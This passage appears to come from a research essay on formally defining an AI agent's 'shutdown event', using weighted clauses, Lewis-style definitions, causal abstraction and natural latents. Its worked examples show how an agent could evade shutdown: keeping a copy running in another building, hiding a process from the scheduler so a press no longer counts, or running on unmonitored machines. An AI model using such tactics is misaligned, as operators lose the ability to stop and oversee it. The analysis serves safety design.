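Here wᵢ is the weight of formula i, and nᵢ(v) is the number of its true groundings in v. A grounding is a formula with its variables replaced by particular objects, so "if x smokes, x gets cancer" has one grounding for each person. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

When formulas are weighted, a world that breaks one becomes less probable but not impossible. *A Knowledge Ecosystem for the Food, Energy, and Water System* (2016) gives an example in which a formula about smoking and cancer has a weight of 3.5 and one saying that friends have the same smoking habits has a weight of 1.0. Breaking the first therefore lowers a world's probability more than breaking the second.

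To apply this to shutdown, we can write each clause as a conditional, such as "if x is the shutdown event, a press causes x", and require that exactly one of the three candidates be the shutdown event. The conditionals for the other two candidates are trivially true and add the same amount in every world, so the probability that x is the shutdown event is proportional to exp(S(x)). If every weight is 1, the scores before the fault are 3, 2 and 2, so candidate a has a probability of 0.58 and the other two have 0.21 each.

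Doubling all the weights leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the probability of a to 0.79. The designer therefore has to set the overall size of the weights to get probabilities from the network, whereas a ranking depends only on their proportions. If she wants only the best candidate, she can ignore the probabilities and find the assignment of truth values that maximises the total weight of the satisfied formulas, as *Location-Based Reasoning about Complex Multi-Agent Behavior* (2014) does.

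The counting problem returns in a new form, because a formula's contribution grows with the number of objects it applies to. Suppose the power clause is that each processor loses power in the shutdown event. On a desktop computer with one processor, the clause has one grounding for each candidate event. In a data centre with 1,000 processors, it has 1,000, so even with a weight of 0.01 it adds 10 points to the mains failure, while event a scores only 3. Weights that work on the desktop can therefore pick out the wrong event just because a system has more processors.

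*Lifted Weight Learning of Markov Logic Networks Revisited* (2019) uses a rescaled count that would prevent this. It divides the number of true groundings by the number of ways to fill in the variables with different objects, so the result always lies between 0 and 1. A thousand processors without power would then count no more than a single one would. Rescaling doesn't help if the designer splits the power clause into three formulas, because each formula still has its own weight.

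### Learning the weights from examples

The designer could try to learn the weights from past shutdowns instead of choosing them. *Relational Models* (2016) describes learning in a Markov logic network as estimating the weights from data. *Lifted Weight Learning of Markov Logic Networks Revisited* relates this to the problem of finding a distribution that matches given averages for how often each formula holds and otherwise involves as few assumptions as possible. This problem has a single optimum, and the averages can come from training data.

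For shutdown, the data would have to include events labelled as shutdowns or not, and record which clauses each event satisfied. According to *Relational Models*, learning makes a closed-world assumption, treating any fact absent from the data as false. Logs seldom record what an operator intended by pressing the button, so the learner would treat most real shutdowns as unintended and give the intent clause too little weight.

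The examples must also include events that satisfy some clauses but not others. Suppose all the data come from desktop computers, where every shutdown satisfied all four clauses and every other event satisfied none. The difference in score between a shutdown and any other event is w_B + w_P + w_I + w_C, so the data can constrain only this total. Weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1 fit exactly as well as 0.1 for the button clause, 3.7 for the power clause and 0.1 for each of the other two. In the data centre, the first set picks out event a and the second picks out the mains failure.

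Programmers often keep weights small by penalizing their squares. With these data, the penalty would make all the weights equal, which happens to give the right answer for four clauses. But if the designer splits the power clause into three, the learner weights all six claims equally, and the mains failure again wins by 4 to 3. The learned weights then reflect how she wrote the clauses and are no evidence of which clauses matter.

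Better examples would solve this. If the operators label event a as a shutdown but not the mains failure, the button and intent clauses must together outweigh all the specification's claims about power, however many there are. If they also reject event c, the cessation clause must have a positive weight. A few such judgements about unusual cases would constrain the weights more than thousands of ordinary desktop shutdowns, but the designer would have to construct the cases or wait for them to occur.

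### When the agent aims for the threshold

Papineau's argument that a vague threshold is usually harmless assumes that few things score close to it. This is reasonable in science, because the definition of "atom" doesn't affect what atoms are like. But if an agent plans around the shutdown event and has any reason to cause or avoid it, the agent can look for the easiest way to land just above or just below the threshold.

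Suppose the program scores each outcome separately, using weights of 2 for button, 1 for power, 2 for intent and 3 for cessation, with a threshold of 5. The operators have rewired the button so that a press also cuts the power in the building, as they intend. Someone has pressed it, and the agent now follows U_S, the utility function that rewards shutting down. The agent also has a copy in another building, and finding and ending every copy takes effort. With invented costs, its options are:

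| What happens after the press | Clauses satisfied | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The power goes off and all copies end | all four | 8 | 40 |
| The power goes off here and a copy continues elsewhere | button, power, intent | 5 | 2 |

Both options reach the threshold, so if U_S gives full credit for any shutdown event, the agent chooses the second. It can do this without wanting to survive, because it only has to prefer the easier way of meeting the definition. The result resembles Bird and Layzell's evolved circuit, which picked up an oscillating signal from nearby computers instead of generating one.

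The weighted form allows this because clauses can substitute for one another. Three clauses that the agent could easily satisfy made up for the one that mattered most. Rewarding the score without a threshold would not remove the problem. The agent would still get the first 5 points for 2 units and then have to decide whether the last 3 points were worth another 38 units.

The designer can stop a particular substitution by choosing the numbers carefully. If W is the total of all the weights and t is the threshold, an event that fails only clause i scores W − wᵢ. The clause is therefore indispensable exactly when

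t > W − wᵢ.

In this example, W is 8 and the cessation clause weighs 3, so a threshold of 6 would make cessation necessary. But it would also exclude event a after the fault, which scores 5. If she raises the weight of the cessation clause to 4 and sets the threshold at 6, event a scores 6 after the fault and still qualifies, while the second option stays at 5 because of the copy in another building. The cessation clause then functions as a core clause, though it isn't labelled as one.

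An agent can also deliberately keep an event's score below the threshold. Suppose the original weights and threshold apply, and the agent follows its normal objective but is instructed never to block a shutdown. Before the fault, event a scores 7. If the agent moves one small process to where the scheduler can't reach it, a press no longer ends all of the agent's computation, and the scheduler's work scores only 4. That work no longer meets the definition of a shutdown, so the instruction doesn't stop the agent from blocking it.

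An agent that searches for the shutdown event only when it adopts a new model has fewer chances to do this, because it can't reclassify each outcome as it plans. But it could still move the process before its next search, and operators who see a low score at that search would need to ask whether the world changed by itself or the agent changed it.

### Required clauses with weighted ones

If a large enough weight turns a clause into a requirement, the designer might as well state the requirement explicitly. Lewis's 1972 paper allows a definition to include some platitudes as conjuncts and leave others in the cluster.

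In the mixed form, an event qualifies if it satisfies every core clause and its score on the remaining clauses reaches the threshold. Markov logic has an exact counterpart. *A Knowledge Ecosystem for the Food, Energy, and Water System* explains that a formula with infinite weight is a hard constraint, so any world that breaks it has zero probability.

Suppose cessation is the only core clause, the button and intent clauses each have a weight of 1, the power clause has a weight of 0, and the threshold is 1. Event c fails the core clause, as does the outcome in which a copy keeps running elsewhere. The mains failure passes the core clause but scores 0, which is below the threshold. Event a scores 2 before the fault and 1 after it, so the term refers to event a both times.

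With so few clauses, numerical weights are hardly necessary. The definition can require that the computation ends and that the event fits the button clause, the intent clause or both. A shutdown may then lack a press or an intention but not both, a condition that sorting the clauses into three classes could not express.

The counting problem remains among the weighted clauses. If the designer split a weighted clause about power into three claims with a weight of 1 each, the mains failure would score 3 and event a only 2. Making cessation a core clause can't prevent this, because both events satisfy it.

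In the mixed form, each core clause makes a shutdown harder for an agent to fake, because meeting the other clauses can't make up for failing that one. But it also makes the definition easier to evade, because the agent has to break only that clause. If the agent leaves one small process out of the scheduler's reach, the cessation clause is false and the event doesn't count as a shutdown.

The two dangers arise at different points in the design, so the designer could use a different definition for each. The test for a complete shutdown could require cessation, so that the agent gets no credit while a copy is still running. The rule for what the agent must not block could drop that requirement and protect anything that fits the button or intent clause. The agent would then have to let the scheduler do its work even if one process was out of reach, let the operators mute the agent, and let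 the button light its lamp.

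## Which words in the definition must keep their meaning?

Every definition so far uses words that the designer leaves undefined. The four clauses rely on "press", "power", "operator", "computation" and "causes", and the agent can look for the shutdown event only if it already knows what these mean. Lewis can take such old terms for granted because his readers speak the language. An agent that replaces its whole world model may no longer know what the old terms mean.

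Some words in the definition must keep their fixed meanings. An objection from 1928 rules out the alternative, in which the designer treats all five words as new terms, adds many clauses about how they relate to one another, and lets the agent look for whatever fits the whole pattern.

### A definition with no fixed words

In the 1920s, Bertrand Russell argued that, apart from our own perceptions, we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things but not what the things or the relations are. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would be almost no knowledge, because for any structure we describe, some relation among the things has that structure, provided there are enough things. We could therefore discover only how many things there are.

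Take a theory on which a press causes the shutdown event and the shutdown event causes silence. If we replace "causes" with a variable, as well as the names of the three items, the theory becomes:

There are three things x, y and z, and a relation R that holds from x to y, from y to z, and in no other case.

A stapler, a mug and a chair fit this theory. In logic, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, so we can let R hold only from the stapler to the mug and from the mug to the chair. The mug is then "the shutdown event". Any other three things fit too, in any order, so among 100 things there are 100 × 99 × 98, or 970,200, ways to fit the theory. Adding clauses would not help, because even for a more elaborate pattern, a suitable relation always exists once there are enough things.

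Newman's objection is a worse problem than the two-button console, where the shutdown terms and the mute terms could be swapped. The console theory failed because it was symmetric, and one extra clause repaired it. Newman's objection also applies to patterns with no symmetry, because we can also choose the relation itself. De Blanc's method of translating between world models ignores the labels on states, but it escapes the objection because it holds fixed which states follow which and what the agent senses in each.

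Hilary Putnam later developed related arguments about whole theories. Leuenberger (2010), in *Humility and Constraints on O-Language*, describes the two threats they pose. One is triviality, where every consistent theory seems to come out true, and the other is indeterminacy, where a true theory doesn't settle what its words refer to. Both would be serious for an agent, because it would always find something that fitted the definition. It would therefore never tell its operators that a term refers to nothing, and it could take the term to refer to anything.

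### Old words for new things

Lewis had to answer a technical version of this worry, John Winnie's 1967 proof that no scientific theory can have a unique realizer. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis accepts that the proof is sound but denies that it affects his account, because Winnie kept the old terms fixed only where they apply to observable things. For example, "is bigger than" had to keep its usual meaning for tables and chairs, but it could relate unobservable particles in any way that made the theory true. Lewis replies that theories constantly use old terms for both observed and unobserved things, and that there is no reason not to give those terms one fixed interpretation throughout.

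Suppose the operators have seen a press cause a lamp to light, but nobody has seen the scheduler work or the mains supply fail. If "causes" had a fixed meaning only for events they had observed, we could interpret it so that a press "causes" the mains failure (event b) and does not "cause" the scheduler's work (event a). The definition made of the button and cessation clauses would then fit b. On Lewis's rule, "causes" means the same for a scheduler as for a lamp, so only a fits.

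Lewis's reply is convincing when applied to people, who understand "bigger than" well enough to apply it to things they have never seen. He adds that understanding an old term doesn't require being able to analyse it. For an agent, though, someone has to make sure that it extends its use of "causes" to a new world model the way the operators would extend theirs. The reply requires this, but Lewis doesn't explain how to do it.

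Papineau agrees that some words must "moor" a definition, and that they need not be words for observable things. He adds that they must include words for physical links, such as "causes", a point he thinks philosophers have seldom noticed. A theory that says only what happens whenever something else happens will fit unintended things. For example, the cooling fans never stop, so they are humming whenever someone presses the button. The hum fits "whenever there is a press, x is under way", but not "a press causes x".

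### Natural kinds and properties

Papineau's second addition restricts candidates to natural properties and kinds. The running example follows this restriction by allowing only a, b and c. A definition needs the restriction even if all its old terms keep their meaning. Suppose we define event d as the scheduler's work if it happens before 2030 and a mains failure if it happens later. Until 2030, d fits the button and cessation clauses just as well as a does.

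It is hard to specify which kinds are natural. Lewis answered Putnam by arguing that if words can refer only to fairly natural properties, then not every consistent theory comes out true. But Leuenberger points out that Lewis later conceded, in effect, that this doesn't remove the indeterminacy, since several sets of perfectly natural properties could still fit one theory. Leuenberger also says that we can neither define fundamentality, Lewis's strictest grade of naturalness, nor give a clear example of a fundamental property. The only clear examples are of properties that aren't fundamental, such as being red, being metallic or having a certain temperature.

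Shutdown would fail this strict test too, since whether an event is a shutdown depends on its relation to a press or an operator. A designer needs a looser standard that admits event a and excludes event d. The obvious one is simplicity, measured by how briefly the agent can describe an event in its own world model. But the length of a description depends on which variables the model has. Suppose it has one variable for the mains supply and one for each of the agent's thousand processes. The agent can then describe a mains failure as "the mains is off", but it needs a thousand conditions to describe the scheduler's work. With a model that has a variable for the number of running processes, it can describe the scheduler's work as "the number falls to zero". A preference for simple events could therefore favour b in the first model and treat a and b alike in the second, even though both models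 describe the same building.

### What could hold the five words in place

It would help to know which words can serve as old terms for an agent, but philosophers have not found a list that everyone must start from. A blog post, *Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms*, points out that defining words by theories can't be a complete account of meaning, because it presupposes old terms that already have a meaning. It argues that for Lewis the rest of the account comes from how speakers use language. For example, "It's raining" means that it's raining because speakers generally try to say it only when it is, and everybody knows this.

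The post also doubts that there is a single basic set of words. Lewis defined causation by counterfactuals, counterfactuals partly by laws of nature, laws partly by objective chance, and chance by ideal degrees of belief. In a comment on the post, the philosopher David Chalmers says Lewis would have been very bothered if such a series of definitions had turned out to be circular, and suggests that it ends with words for space and time. Both the post and Chalmers accept that there may be some choice about which words to take as basic. A designer can likewise explain "power" by what a meter reads, or "meter" by what it measures, but if she does both, neither explanation connects the agent to the building.

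An agent that has learned language from people may have learned "press" as they did, from how the word is used. The designer needs to define "shutdown" because people apply that word too loosely for usage to fix its meaning, as they did with the Montana bill. A good old term is therefore one that people already apply consistently and that the agent can check against the world.

"Power" meets this standard best. Anyone can measure power, and the word has kept its use through large changes in physics. "Press" is nearly as good, because an operator can demonstrate a press while the agent watches, and the demonstration identifies a real event whatever model the agent later adopts. But it doesn't settle what would count as a press if a network message replaced the button.

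"Operator" names a role, and nobody can tell whether a person holds it by examining them. The agent would need a register of operators or an address where it can send questions, and someone would have to keep these up to date. The sale of the company might change who belongs on the register, though a new theory of physics wouldn't.

"Causes" is different because it belongs to the form of a planner's model more than to its content. An agent that plans has to compare what would follow from each of its possible actions, so its next model must represent what those actions bring about, whatever objects it contains. Some notion of causation should therefore survive a complete change of objects, though it may differ from the operators' notion in hard cases, such as a press that stops the system a second before a timer would have.

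The power clause thus has the most stable wording of the four, but it is also the clause that excluded event a in the data centre. Stable wording keeps a definition referring to the same thing, which doesn't help if the designer chose the wrong thing. The cessation clause, which every successful definition contained, depends on "computation", the word of the five whose meaning is hardest to keep fixed.

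### When any mapping counts as a computation

We can describe what a processor does as a computation only by mapping its physical states to the steps of an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose that the mapping must preserve causes and effects. If we change a step in the algorithm and make the corresponding change in the physical system, the results must correspond too. This relation is called causal abstraction. They stress that whether a system implements an algorithm depends on which mappings we allow.

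Geiger and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that decides whether two pairs of inputs are either both matched or both unmatched. It checks each pair for a match, then compares the two results. They also describe a circuit that computes the result for the first pair and the final answer, but has no separate component for the second pair. A mapping from the circuit to the algorithm can still recover the second pair's result, because it can be deduced from the first result and the final answer. But the algorithm allows us to change only the first pair's result, and doing that in the circuit would require replacing the workings of both components, because the circuit computes its final answer directly from the inputs. Geiger and colleagues therefore question whether the circuit carries out the algorithm.

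With no limit on the mappings, the answer is nearly always yes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any neural network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer of the network loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output.
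- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right answers to the task.

The theorem covers changes that copy part of the network's activity from one input into its processing of another. It holds roughly because the activity in each layer identifies the input completely and can lead to any output. A complicated enough mapping can therefore work like a lookup table and turn each copied pattern into one that produces the answer the algorithm requires.

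Sutter and colleagues then checked whether a computer could learn such mappings. In their main experiment, a small three-layer network solved the task about two pairs. With linear mappings, which only rotate or reflect the space of activity, the match with the algorithm became much worse in the third layer. With flexible non-linear mappings, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The flexible mappings also matched the algorithm in more than 80% of tests on an untrained network with random weights.

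A second experiment tested whether language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters could complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" after a passage that mentions Juana and Kristi. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, yet flexible mappings matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The fifth assumption, that the network solves the task, was evidently not needed in practice.

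This resembles Newman's objection, except that Newman let the relation vary, whereas Sutter and colleagues hold causation fixed, since they actually change the network's activity and record what happens. The result is still trivial because they let the candidates be anything a mapping can define. Papineau's first addition, fixing the meaning of "causes", is therefore not enough without his second, restricting the candidates to natural ones.

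The cessation clause has a similar weakness, although the theorem is about neural networks rather than racks in a data centre. Putnam and John Searle argued that on a careless account of computation, almost any physical system computes almost anything. If the agent may use any mapping, it could describe an idle but powered rack as still running its program, so nothing short of a power cut would satisfy the clause. It could also choose a mapping on which its computation had ended while its processes were still running.

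Researchers usually prevent such results by allowing only linear mappings. This helps, but *Parasite Features*, a follow-up study by Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), found that it doesn't exclude every spurious match. The study tested a language model on an invented grammar rule, under which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". The model didn't follow this rule, but there was still a linear mapping under which it appeared to. One direction in the model's activity separated men from women, another controlled whether the verb was singular or plural, and the mapping joined the two.

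They found the same kind of false match in a model that adds two-digit numbers, where the mapping seemed to locate carrying a one. When they removed the two dimensions that the mapping used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it hardly needed them. They acknowledge that other parts of the model might have compensated. A tester who looked for "shutdown" inside an agent could make a similar mistake by combining a direction that separates presses from other inputs with one that makes the agent go quiet.

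The designer should therefore write the mapping into the specification rather than let the agent choose one after a press. She could say, for instance, that the computation consists of the processes on a certain list and any processes they start. But "process" is itself an old term, and it could refer to nothing in a world model without processes. She could also test the mapping on cases not used to choose it. When Sutter and Minder's group trained a mapping on one set of names and tested it on others, the mapping failed, as a lookup table would. Such a test is useful but not sufficient, because the false match in the grammar experiment passed on held-out sentences.

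### Variables that any model must contain

Some variables might keep their meaning whatever model comes next. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give exact conditions for this in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variable accounts for the whole connection between the two parts, so anyone who knows its value learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation.

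They prove that Alice can be certain of computing her variable from Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if she could also work hers out from either part of the world alone. This second condition is called redundancy, and a variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. One example is the temperature of a gas. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about one portion from the details of a distant one.

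If each part alone reveals Alice's variable, then the two parts share that information, and any variable that accounts for everything they share must contain it. Conversely, Bob could use either part of the world as his hidden variable, since each trivially accounts for the connection between them. Both of these choices contain Alice's variable only if she can compute it from each part.

The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose the two parts of the world are monitors on two racks, and Alice's variable is whether the agent is running anywhere. Both monitors show activity 45% of the time, neither does 45% of the time, and each shows activity alone 5% of the time. If the first monitor is quiet, there is a 10% chance that the agent is running on the other rack. On average, seeing one monitor leaves 0.23 bits of uncertainty about whether the agent is running, where a fair coin toss has 1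 bit. If a new model fully accounts for the connection between the monitors, the theorem guarantees that its variables leave at most twice that, or 0.47 bits. The uncertainty without any information is 0.99 bits, so even occasional partial stops weaken the guarantee a great deal.

The four clauses meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Clause | Could two separate parts of the world each reveal it? |
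|---|---|
| power | yes: lights, fans and meters all show whether the power is on |
| cessation | partly: each rack shows it if the whole system stops together, but one hidden process can escape notice |
| button | the press, yes, if a log and a camera both record it; that it caused the event, no |
| intent | only if the operators write down or state what they mean |

The power clause again comes first because its words are likely to keep their meaning. The button clause has a further problem, because Wentworth and Lorell's conditions concern only probabilities, and a press that causes a stop can have the same probabilities as a press that merely accompanies one. Their theorem could preserve the meaning of "press" in a new model, but the meaning of "causes" has to come from how the agent plans.

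The theorem doesn't remove the need for old terms either. Alice and Bob must already agree on the two parts of the world and on what to expect from them. An agent's sensors can provide this agreement if they stay the same, but a new model usually makes some new predictions, and the theorem applies only to observations where the old and new models' predictions match. Natural latents don't always exist, and where one does, the theorem guarantees that a translation is possible but not that anyone will find it. If "running or stopped" is a natural latent, it remains one when we swap the two values, so an agent that has found the right variable also needs an old term to identify which value is the shutdown.

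A designer can make a clause more durable by adding redundancy herself. She could have the press recorded in two places and put independent monitors on every rack, each able to show whether the agent's processes have ended. An agent with a new world model would then have good reason to keep some variable that explains why the monitors agree. But the monitors would have to cover every machine where the agent could run, because a copy on an unmonitored machine could keep running while all the monitors showed that the agent had stopped.
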